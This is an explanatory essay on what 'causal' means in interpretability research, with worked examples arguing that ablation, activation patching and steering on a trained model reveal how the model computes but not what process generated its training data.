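# What "causal" means for representations in interpretability research, and why interventions on a model do not show what generated its data

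## Two causal systems: the trained model and the process behind its data

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In much recent work, researchers change something inside a network, run it again and compare the results. If the output changes, they commonly call the thing they changed "causal". Causal representation learning (CRL), a neighbouring field, uses the same word for variables outside the network, namely those that produced the data, such as the illness behind a set of symptoms. CRL studies the conditions under which researchers can recover these variables from observations.

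"Causal" can mean that a trained model uses something, which is a claim about software, or that something produced the data, which is a claim about the world or the simulator the data came from. Either claim can be true without the other, and researchers disagree about how far evidence that a model uses something bears on how its data was produced.

### Activations, representations and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work by hand, a network that takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and returns the larger. The network has three units between its input and output.

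- Y₁ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative
- Y₂ = x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative
- Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). Given 5 and 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

A representation is a part or function of a network's activations that someone takes to stand for something. Here Y₁ and Y₂ together can stand for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. Geiger and colleagues merge them into a single yes-or-no variable and show that the network then reduces to a two-step algorithm that compares the numbers and returns the one the comparison selects. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that predicts the effects of interventions on the more detailed one.

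Nobody can tell what the parts of a large network represent just by looking at them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write a representation as h = φ(a), where a is the activations and φ is a map that researchers may have to learn. One popular way to learn φ is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features. Another common tool is the probe, a separate classifier trained to predict a labelled property of the inputs from the activations they produce. If the classifier succeeds, the property is decodable.

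Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts a text's sentiment from a network's twelfth layer with 92% accuracy. This would show that sentiment is decodable, meaning that an external classifier can extract it from that layer, but the rest of the network might not use it. Joshi and colleagues also cite earlier experiments. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that probes can score well even on labels assigned at random, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has memorised. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that how easily a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on it.

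### Interventions on a trained model

We need to intervene on a representation to find out what the network does with it. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). This is different from observing that the variable has that value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with a function that returns x₁ and ignores its other input, x₂. The two inputs are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. In observed data, x₂ therefore predicts the output perfectly, and E[Y | X₂ = 1] = 1. But setting x₂ to 1 doesn't change x₁ or the output, so E[Y | do(X₂ = 1)] = ½.

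A trained network is a causal model in this sense. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat the network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output, and report that a "causal method" in interpretability generally means one that intervenes on part of the model or its inputs. Networks are unusually convenient for such work because researchers can measure and set every number in them exactly, whereas nobody can set every variable in an economy or a brain.

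Three kinds of edit recur, and each acts on the trained model.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a default value, such as zero or its average. In the small network, setting Y₁ to 0 on the input (5, 3) lowers the output from 5 to 4.

An **interchange intervention**, also called activation patching, replaces a representation with the value it takes on another input. On (7, 3), Y₁ is 4. Copying that 4 into the run on (5, 3) gives an output of 6. Researchers can check whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions for which it does.

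**Steering** adds a chosen vector to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. Adding 4 to Y₂ on (5, 3) moves the output to 7. It also leaves Y₁ and Y₂ both positive, a state that no pair of inputs can produce. Geiger and colleagues warn that steering can push a network into states that ordinary inputs never produce, so it may reveal how to control the network without revealing how it normally computes.

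In a typical interpretability result, a representation is "causal" if changing it alters the model's output while the rest of the computation runs as usual. For example, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that tracks how uncertain the model is about its next word. The researchers steered along this direction towards target uncertainties from 0 to 0.93 nats (a unit of uncertainty), but the output's actual uncertainty moved by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. Steering a representation of surprise over a comparable range moved the output's uncertainty by roughly the full amount. The paper therefore describes the uncertainty representation as "not causal". The experiment did not test how anyone came to write the text on which Meta trained the model.

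### The process behind the data

The small network takes in two numbers, and so far they have come from nowhere. Suppose they are the readings of two thermometers in a greenhouse, and that sunshine drives both. The causal chain now starts well before the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, draw such a chain in general form:

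W → X → Z → Y

W is the world, X the input data, Z the activations and Y the output. The arrow from W to X stands for observation. For a collection of handwritten digits, the world includes the people drawing with pen and paper, and observation covers the cameras and digitising that turned their drawings into data. The data-generating process runs from W to X, and its generating variables are those whose values help determine the observed data. The remaining arrows are part of the network. Li and colleagues remark that work on probing does not always distinguish the world from the data.

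The data-generating process often produces labels as well as inputs, so each system has its own output. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset that allows effects on both outputs to be measured. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, noise or ambiance) had been different, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Other crowdworkers rated the texts. In the paper's toy example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter gets four stars, and the same review with a friendly waiter gets five. The one-star difference estimates the effect of service on human ratings. The difference between a classifier's scores for the two texts gives the effect of service on the classifier. These two effects may differ. For example, a classifier that had learned nothing about waiters would give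 both texts the same score.

Cause and effect can even run in opposite directions in the two systems. An illness causes symptoms, but in a diagnostic classifier the recorded symptoms cause the prediction. To avoid confusing the two systems, Janzing and colleagues use separate symbols for an object's true features and the numbers entered into the algorithm. They stress that they are studying the causality of the "technical input / output system". *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) concludes that an effect obtained by intervening on a model does not, in general, indicate causality in real life.

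One diagram can include both systems. Geiger and colleagues draw one for the restaurant reviews, and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) likewise has real-world concepts causing the data and the data causing the prediction. The joint diagram still shows where an edit acts. Overwriting an activation can change the predicted rating, but it does not change the review, the waiter or the lobster.

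CRL researchers study the process that produces the network's input. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes the task as recovering hidden factors, and the dependences among them, from observed features. In one of its examples, gene expression, the observed features are the activity levels of genes in individual cells, the hidden factors are biological processes, and switching on a factor changes the activity of the associated genes. CRL researchers study when such factors are identifiable, meaning that the evidence and stated assumptions determine them up to harmless differences such as their order and scale.

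"Representation" therefore changes meaning along with "causal". *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) defines a data-generating process as a set of possible actions together with the distribution of the data under each, and a representation as a function of the data. Neither definition involves a neural network. "Feature" is also ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers use it for any meaningful information they can extract from activations, without committing strongly to what generated the data, whereas CRL presupposes that true generating factors exist.

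Translating between the fields can hide the difference between the two systems. *Understanding Language Models 1* (Song, 2026) has a table that pairs patching, ablation and steering with do-operations on internal variables, and "feature" with "causal variable". The pairing of edits with do-operations is exact. A feature that passes an intervention test is a causal variable of the network, but the test does not show whether it also matches a variable that generated the data.

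### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. Questions about association, on the first rung, are about whether A goes with B. Questions about intervention, on the second, are about whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions, on the third, are about whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one.

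Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, when a chatbot declines a request. Let y record whether the model refuses. If a representation h predicts refusal, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), the two are associated. An intervention replaces h with another value h′, and comparing p(y | do(h := h′)) with the usual refusal rate shows the effect. The counterfactual question is what change to h would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had tricked it into complying. They hold that answering it requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed, which ordinary patching does not supply.

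All three questions are about the chatbot. The ladder also applies to the world, so we have to identify a claim's rung and the system it concerns separately. The restaurant reviews give an example of every combination of rung and system.

| Rung | Process behind the reviews | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do diners who complain of noise give fewer stars? | Can a probe read complaints of noise from the activations? |
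| Intervention | If the owner lays carpet, do ratings rise? | If a researcher overwrites the noise representation, does the predicted rating change? |
| Counterfactual | Would this diner, who gave two stars, have given four in a quieter room? | On this review, would the prediction have differed had the noise representation held another value? |

A researcher who follows up a probe with a patching experiment moves from correlational to interventional evidence, but that evidence is still about the model rather than the process that generated its data. A restaurant owner who lays carpet and observes how diners respond has interventional evidence about the diners, but none about any classifier.

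### Used and generating

*Null importance* (2026), a paper on what it means for a feature to matter, distinguishes four kinds of relevance: statistical, predictive, functional and causal. Functional relevance concerns the function the model computes, and causal relevance concerns the world. A feature can have both of these, either one alone, or neither. The invented examples below illustrate the four cases with a model that predicts star ratings from review text.

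| | Helped to generate the reviews | Did not help to generate them |
|---|---|---|
| **Used by the model** | The quality of the food. Bad meals led diners to complain, and editing the model's representation of food quality changes its prediction. | A running tally of kind words minus harsh ones. The model computes it and relies on it, but no diner wrote from a tally. |
| **Not used by the model** | The diner's home country. It shaped the spelling, and a probe can detect it, but erasing it leaves the predicted rating alone. | Whether the review has an even number of letters. No diner wrote with this in mind, and the prediction does not depend on it. |

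Like the tally, the greenhouse network's comparison of the two thermometers is a cause in the trained model but not in the process that generated its data. The network's output depends on this comparison, but sunshine set the readings, and nothing in the greenhouse compared them.

Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, provides a real example of something that a model uses and that also helped generate its data. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical study, includes among its criteria for a representation that an internal state carries information about the thing represented and plays a causal role in the system's behaviour. Altering the states in Othello-GPT that carry information about the board changed the network's predicted moves, so the study concludes that they play that role. This puts the board position in the top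 row. We know from the rules of Othello, not from this experiment, that it also belongs in the left-hand column, because the position determines which moves are legal and so helped determine the lists of moves.

### Text that the model writes itself

Language models complicate the picture because their output is itself data. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that was an excellent predictor of sentiment. Li and colleagues use it as a worked example. In their chain the world contains the shoppers and their emotions, the data are the reviews, and the neuron is a model of the writer's state of mind. (A later paper questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction. Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.)

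The network can also write reviews, one character at a time, and holding the neuron at a fixed value while it writes changes the text. A representation can therefore be causal in a third sense, by helping to produce the model's own text. The neuron does help generate data here, and intervening on the network is the right way to test that, but the data are the new reviews. Shoppers wrote the Amazon reviews before the neuron had learned anything. If someone later trained another network on the machine-written reviews, the neuron would be a generating variable for that network's training data. For the shoppers' reviews, it would still be only a representation that the first network causally uses.

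## Why interventions on a model cannot show what generated its data

Editing the sentiment neuron cannot show how shoppers came to write their reviews, however precise the edit, because the shoppers affected the network only through the text they wrote.

1. Training uses only the data. Once an engineer has chosen an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, the dataset determines the model's weights.
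2. Suppose two processes would yield data with the same distribution. They would then yield the same trained model or, because samples and seeds vary by chance, the same spread of models.
3. The result of an intervention depends only on the model, the test inputs and the edit.
4. Every possible result is therefore equally probable under either process, so no result can favour one over the other.

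A process G generates a dataset D, training on D produces weights θ, and an intervention on the trained model gives a result R. In this chain, G → D → θ → R, the result depends on G only through D. So if p(D | G₁) = p(D | G₂) for every dataset D, then p(R | G₁) = p(R | G₂) for every result R. By Bayes' rule, observing R multiplies the odds between G₁ and G₂ by the ratio of these last two probabilities, which is 1, so the odds do not change.

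*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on evaluating causal claims in interpretability, spells out step 3. It treats the input as the only thing that enters the network's causal model from outside. Together, the input and the intervention determine every activation and the output. Test inputs cannot show which process generated the data, because held-out data have the same distribution under both processes and made-up inputs come from the researcher.

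The chain also has a stronger implication: once the dataset is given, the result of an intervention adds no information about the process that generated it, so p(R | D, G) = p(R | D). A model can still be a convenient way to find patterns in its data. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) show how to do this in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, and complain that researchers often conflate auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon. In their example, a linear model of Portuguese students' grades predicts 0.77 more points in mathematics for each extra point in Portuguese. They hold that such analyses reveal only associations unless the researcher adds assumptions. Associations cannot distinguish two processes that produce the same data distribution.

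Such pairs of processes are not rare. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied networks designed for causal questions, with a separate small network for each variable in the world. Setting a variable in such a model is meant to predict what would happen if someone set it in reality. They proved that these models can match any causal model with random background causes on all three of Pearl's rungs. But they also proved that a match on observational data almost never guarantees a match on interventions. The causal models for which it does form a set of measure zero, so a randomly drawn causal model has probability zero of being one of them.

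### One network for two directions of cause

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* uses a distribution in which A and B are jointly normal with mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. Either of the following processes produces it.

- **A causes B.** A is a standard normal variable, and B = A + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1.
- **B causes A.** B is normal with variance 2, and A = 0.5B + M, where M is independent normal noise with variance 0.5.

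With normal noise in both cases, the variances and the covariance are the same. Together with the means, they completely determine a joint normal distribution, so no amount of observational data can distinguish the two processes.

Now suppose a network is trained to predict A from B with the smallest squared error. The best prediction is 0.5B, where 0.5 is the covariance of A and B divided by the variance of B. If the network stores B in one unit and then halves it, an input of 1 gives an output of 0.5. Patching the unit to 5, its value when the input is 5, changes the output to 2.5. Every other patch also matches the hypothesised algorithm "halve B", so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

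Suppose someone then sets B to 5 in the world.

| | If A causes B | If B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| What the network learns | 0.5B | 0.5B |
| Output after patching the B unit to 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean of A after someone sets B to 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

If B causes A, the patched network happens to predict correctly how A would respond to setting B. The same prediction is wrong if A causes B, because setting B does not change A. A hidden common cause of A and B could also produce the same distribution, and setting B would again leave A's mean at 0.

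### A generating variable or a mixture

The variables can be as uncertain as the arrows between them. Let a network's inputs z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normals, and let the label be their sum, s = z₁ + z₂. Define d = z₁ − z₂. Both s and d have variance 2, and their covariance is Var(z₁) − Var(z₂) = 0. Since s and d are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent.

The same data could therefore arise from a process that draws s and d independently, sets z₁ = (s + d)/2 and z₂ = (s − d)/2, and copies s into the label. This process gives every combination of inputs and label the same probability as before.

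A network with one hidden unit can solve the task by storing z₁ + z₂ and passing it on. On the inputs (1, 2), the unit holds 3, and patching in its value from (4, 2) changes the output to 6. The unit holds a generating variable if s and d are the causes, but a mixture of two generating variables if z₁ and z₂ are.

Anyone who wanted to change the label in the world would need to know whether z₁ and z₂ produce it or s does. Setting z₁ to 3 raises the label's mean to 3 if z₁ and z₂ produce the label, but leaves the mean at 0 if s does, because the intervention then only overwrites one of the effects of s.

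A wider network might have a second unit that holds z₁ − z₂ but whose connection to the output has zero weight. A probe could read d perfectly from that unit, yet ablating it would not change the output. So d would be decodable but unused, even if it had helped to generate the inputs. Another network might store z₁ in one unit and z₂ in the other and add them. All these networks make the same predictions.

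The same data and seed would have produced separate units for z₁ and z₂ even if s and d had been the causes, so finding those units is not evidence that z₁ and z₂, rather than s and d, are the true causes. Other pairs are also candidates, since rotating (z₁, z₂) by any angle gives another pair of independent standard normals. Joshi and colleagues cite the general results behind this example, which prove that nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled observations without additional structure.

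Training produces some solutions more often than others, but this tendency comes from the architecture and the training procedure, which are the same whichever process generated the data. If most seeds produced units for z₁ and z₂, that would be evidence that the process uses those variables only if training tends to produce units that match the world's variables. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that it does, because standard training does not enforce such a match for individual units. Some techniques even discourage it, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

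*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines whether explanations of a trained model recover the direction and strength of effects in the process that generated its data. Agreement varied substantially between pairings of dataset and model, even where average performance looked strong. One factor the paper studies is the "Rashomon effect", in which equally accurate models represent the same task differently.

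### How use and generation come apart

A model can rely on something that did not cause what it predicts. For example, it can predict a cause from its effect, use a correlated proxy, or use a mixture of the variables that generated the data.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) called predicting causes from effects "anticausal prediction" and observed that it is ubiquitous in machine learning. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is one example. Classifying handwritten digits is another, because a person's decision to write a 7 causes the image the classifier sees. Editing the classifier's representation of the horizontal stroke may change the predicted digit, but editing the image would not change which digit the person meant to write.

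*Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) draws the world and the predictor in one diagram, with separate variables for the target, Y, and the prediction, Ŷ. Every input to the model has an arrow into Ŷ, so an input that is an effect of Y is still a cause of Ŷ. If nothing in the graph causes Y, changing an input can change Ŷ but not Y.

They warn that confusing what changes a model's output with what changes the outcome in the world can be fatal. Suppose a classifier labels patients healthy or sick from their medicine dose, blood pressure and heart rate, and gives the dose a large weight. A doctor might conclude that changing the dose will make a patient healthy. But a higher dose may raise the patient's heart rate and blood pressure and do further harm.

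In a causal graph of a predictive model, arrows point into the prediction Ŷ because the model computes Ŷ from its inputs. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) builds such graphs under two rules: the prediction never causes an input, and no hidden variable affects both an input and the prediction. Both rules are safe for this kind of software, but they would be very strong assumptions about most diseases.

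A model can use a variable that correlates with an outcome but does not cause it. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers correlate with the human birth rate. A model that predicts births well might use stork counts, and patching the stork count would then change its output, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate.

If z₁ and z₂ are the causes, the unit that holds z₁ + z₂ is a mixture of them. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a messier example from Chris Olah and colleagues, in which a single unit in a real image classifier responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Editing that unit might well change the classifier's output, but no cat, car or bee gets its appearance from a variable that combines the three.

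### The precedent in brain decoding

Neuroscientists encountered the same problem with models trained on brain recordings. An encoding model predicts brain activity from an experimental condition, such as which sound a subject heard. A decoding model predicts the condition from the activity. To test whether a decoder depends on a feature, researchers commonly shuffle that feature's values across trials and check whether accuracy falls. This is an intervention on the decoder's input and is closely related to ablation.

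*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) explains what can be concluded about the brain from such tests. The conclusion depends on whether the model is an encoding or a decoding model, and on whether the condition is a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity, or a response, which comes after it.

| | Feature varies with the condition (encoding) | Decoder needs the feature (decoding) |
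|---|---|---|
| **Condition is a stimulus** | The feature is an effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| **Condition is a response** | Inconclusive, since the feature and the response may share a cause | Inconclusive |

Two small causal graphs show why the decoding results for stimuli are inconclusive. In S → X₁ ← X₂, let S be the stimulus, X₂ be background activity, and X₁ = S + X₂. The best decoder computes X₁ − X₂, which equals S. Shuffling X₂ would ruin its accuracy, although the stimulus has no effect on X₂. In S → X₁ → X₂, the stimulus does affect X₂, but a good decoder can ignore X₂ because X₁ already contains all the information X₂ has about S.

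The table has one conclusive entry because the experimenter can assign stimuli at random. Random assignment rules out the possibility that brain activity influenced the stimulus or that something else influenced both. The experimenter cannot randomly assign a subject's responses, so the same encoding model supports only weaker conclusions when the condition is a response.

Decoders are still useful in combination with encoding models. If a feature varies with the stimulus but the best decoder is just as accurate without it, the stimulus affects that feature only indirectly, through other recorded features. Weichwald and colleagues applied this rule to recordings from 18 men instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that the instruction affected some higher brain areas, including the precuneus, only through other cortical activity.

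Their rules assume that the analyst has found every relevant feature and that no two influences cancel out exactly. An interpretability researcher who ablates part of a trained network is usually in a weaker position, because the network may not be the best possible predictor, so a feature it does not use is not necessarily redundant.

### When the generator is known

The argument applies to processes that researchers cannot distinguish from one another using the data. If they already know the process that generated the data, as with the rules of Othello, an intervention only has to establish whether the model uses one of that process's variables.

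Researchers can also intervene on the generator. *ICON decomposition* (2026) audits image networks for shortcuts by varying the variables of an image generator, 16 of them in one set-up, and measuring how much of the variation in the network's activations each one accounts for. Only variables that causally affect the image can contribute. The result does concern a generating variable, because the do-operation acts on the process that generates the images, but the experimenters had to know the generator to run the test.

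Natural data rarely allow this, but partial knowledge can help. The definition of a "world model" that Li and colleagues propose requires two functions that agree, one from the network's activations to the model and another from the world to the model. For the sentiment neuron, people who label the reviews supply the function from the world, and patching the neuron cannot replace their labels.

### When the data include experiments

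Step 2 applies only to processes that yield the same data, and recorded experiments can make the data differ. In the example of A and B, suppose the data also include records in which someone set B at random, marked to distinguish them from ordinary observations. For ordinary observations, the network still learns 0.5B. For the marked records, it learns 0.5B if B causes A, and 0 if A causes B. The two processes now produce different networks, and either patching or a plot of the marked records would reveal the difference.

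This depends on the experimental records being marked. Suppose half the records come from unmarked experiments in which B keeps its usual variance of 2. If A causes B, the network learns 0.25B, the average of the two rules. It would learn the same thing if there were no experiments and A and B had a covariance of 0.5.

Language models train on text that describes many experiments. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) gives the example of Alice eating a cake to see whether she will grow. Butkus and Kriegeskorte argue that passively received data need not be purely observational, so next-word prediction might teach a network about causes.

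To test this, they generated text from 59,049 small causal models, each with four variables. Some strings contained samples, often drawn after explicitly marked interventions, and others contained answers to counterfactual questions. They trained a transformer on this text, but for 1,000 of the causal models they included only the samples. The transformer's predicted averages for counterfactual questions about these 1,000 models still had a mean absolute error of only 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a simple baseline.

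Butkus and Kriegeskorte also trained probes to read the causal models' weights from the transformer's activations. In one example, they edited the activations until a probe read one weight as 1 instead of 0, and the transformer's answers changed to match the altered causal model. This is good evidence that the transformer uses its representation of the causal model. But they could check that the representation matches the process behind the text only because they had written all 59,049 causal models.

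An agent can also gather new evidence after training. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that agents trained by imitating experts could discover and use causal links absent from their training data, provided they could intervene on their environment at test time. Training on data from many environments can also separate processes that look the same in any one of them.

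### When researchers add assumptions

Assumptions from outside the data can rule out one of two processes that the data alone cannot separate. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that if each effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise, such a model generally fits in only one direction. Let B = A + N, with A and N independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A must be 1 when B is 2, but can be anything from −1 to 1 when B is 0. The spread of A therefore depends on B, so A cannot be a function of B plus independent noise, and under this assumption B cannot be the cause. The method fails for linear relationships with normal noise, which is why it cannot determine the direction when A and B are normal.

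Causal direction can also affect how much a model benefits from extra data. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect. Under that assumption, extra unlabeled inputs should be useless when the inputs cause the target, but may help when the target causes the inputs. In their reanalysis of published regression results, extra inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets in which the target caused the inputs (p = 0.0156), but did not significantly reduce it on the nine in which the inputs caused the target (p = 0.6523). However, they had sorted the datasets by hand, using what they knew about each subject.

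Time order is another common assumption. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove that a past value directly causes a later one exactly when the predicted distribution of the later value is sensitive to it, given all the other past values. A transformer trained to forecast can therefore reveal the causal graph. The proof assumes that

- no hidden variable creates spurious links
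- causes always precede their effects by at least one step
- the model's window reaches back far enough to include every cause
- influences do not cancel out exactly.

The proof applies to any model that fits the distribution, so it does not depend on what happens inside a transformer. It relies heavily on the assumption about hidden variables. If a hidden variable affects B at one step and A at the next, a forecaster will use B to predict A, and its output will be sensitive to B even though the causal graph has no arrow from B to A. *Models with a Cause* proves a similar result for text, showing that a unique causal model can be recovered from token sequences if they have a temporal order and meet standard causal assumptions.

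Inferring causal structure from a forecasting model's weights is riskier. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (Lade, Jasti and colleagues, 2026) examined a sequence model whose weights seemed to reflect which time series drive which others. Early experiments suggested that interventional data improved the result, with p < 10⁻⁵. Only a "narrow characterization result" survived five stages of tests, which included control groups of matched size.

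These limits matter most to scientists who hope to learn about nature from models trained on scientific data. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that interpretability tools have found biological concepts in protein language models, but it calls the overall record mixed and objects that such research interprets the model, not the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) is more hopeful, treating a mechanism found in a model as a source of precise hypotheses about the world, which scientists must then test against independent evidence. For example, the network that learned 0.5B suggests that raising B will raise A, and a single experiment that raises the real B could refute this.

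## The case for claiming only a causal role inside the model

Interventions on a model cannot show what generated its data, but on one view this is no loss for interpretability, because the model is what researchers set out to explain. Geiger and colleagues, for example, take the fundamental aim of explainable AI to be explaining why a model makes the predictions it does. Suppose the restaurant classifier gives a review two stars because its tally of kind and harsh words came out low, although the noise is what bothered the diner. An explanation of the prediction has to mention the tally. The noise explains why the diner was unhappy, but anyone who used it to guess how the classifier would rate the next review would guess badly.

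A network's weights and activations already give a complete causal explanation of every output but, as Geiger and colleagues point out, people cannot understand it in that form. Researchers want a simpler explanation, and they need a way to check that it is faithful to how the network works rather than just plausible. People who hold this view use interventions to check this.

### Why researchers moved from probes to interventions

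A probe can find a property that plays no part in producing the output. Two small circuits that solve the hierarchical equality task show how. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For inputs x₁ to x₄, the answer is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes both circuits. The first consists of three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

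- In the first circuit, B₁ compares x₁ with x₂, B₂ compares x₃ with x₄, and the output C compares B₁ with B₂.
- In the second circuit, D₁ compares x₁ with x₂, D₂ works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂.

If every input is 0 or 1, both circuits are right on all 16 combinations. A probe on either B₁ or D₁ could detect with perfect accuracy whether the first pair matches. But flipping B₁ always reverses the output, while flipping D₁ never changes it, because nothing downstream depends on D₁.

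Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found a similar problem in latent reasoning models. Many language models reason by writing out intermediate steps in words. A latent reasoning model instead feeds a vector of its own activations back in as its next input, several times, before it answers. Several groups have tried to decode these vectors, which are called latent thoughts. When a model called Coconut solved puzzles about following links through a graph, its latent thoughts seemed to hold several candidate paths at once and then narrow them down, as a breadth-first search does. In another model, CODI, they seemed to hold the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

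Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in control models. One control went through Coconut's training curriculum but used learned tokens in place of latent thoughts, so it had no feedback. It still showed the search pattern. When they kept the feedback but disturbed the curriculum, the pattern reversed. On arithmetic, they could decode correct intermediate results more often from the learned-token control than from CODI. They then removed the latent thoughts or learned tokens and measured how often each model still answered correctly.

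| Model | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Learned tokens, no feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph puzzles, Coconut showed the search pattern but did about as well without the thoughts that contained it. On arithmetic, it lost most of its accuracy without the thoughts, while the version with the disturbed curriculum improved. Probably no one could have predicted these differences from the decoded patterns.

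A latent thought that a model can do without may still affect its answers. When Aswal and colleagues strongly amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the model's training loss was most sensitive, Coconut's answers to the graph puzzles changed significantly more often than when they amplified random directions. They therefore treat influence as a matter of degree, and they call influence on behaviour a necessary but not sufficient sign of a mechanism. Their main experiments used small models, all trained from GPT-2 small, with only six latent thoughts.

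### Matching a network to an algorithm

Removing a component can show that a network needs it, but not what the network does with it. Geiger and colleagues make this point about ablations that try to erase a concept. The simple causal model behind such an experiment records whether the concept is present or erased, but has no variable for the concept itself. To find out how a network uses a component, researchers can write down an algorithm and test whether parts of the network behave like the algorithm's variables.

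Causal abstraction makes this precise. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One function, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

A researcher can get from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm either by running the network under the intervention and then translating the result, or by translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state.

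Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a hand-built network that the first XNOR circuit abstracts. It uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0. Its first hidden layer has four units:

- H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
- H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Write p for H₁ + H₂ and q for H₃ + H₄. Then p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q does the same for the second pair. Another hidden layer and the output unit together compute

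Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

If p and q are equal, Y is 0, which means yes. If they differ, Y is 0.01, which means no.

The translation from the network to the circuit sets B₁ to 1 when H₁ = H₂, B₂ to 1 when H₃ = H₄, and C to 1 when Y is 0, and it ignores the second hidden layer. It gives B₁ the same value for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it discards which of two mismatched objects was which. Geiger and colleagues defend such merging in *Causal Abstraction* with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird pecks at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. The network's answer likewise depends on whether the first pair matches, not on how it fails to match.

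With (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base input and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, an interchange intervention copies H₁ and H₂ from the source run into the base run. The corresponding intervention in the circuit copies B₁.

| | H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄ | Y | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with the first comparison from the source | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

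After the swap, the network and the circuit both output yes. The swap transferred the information that the source's first pair doesn't match. It cannot have simply carried over the source's answer, because both original inputs give no.

This swap has 16 × 16 = 256 possible pairs of base and source. The network's output matches the circuit's for all of them, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. The outputs match because Y depends only on p and q, which carry the same information as B₁ and B₂ on every input.

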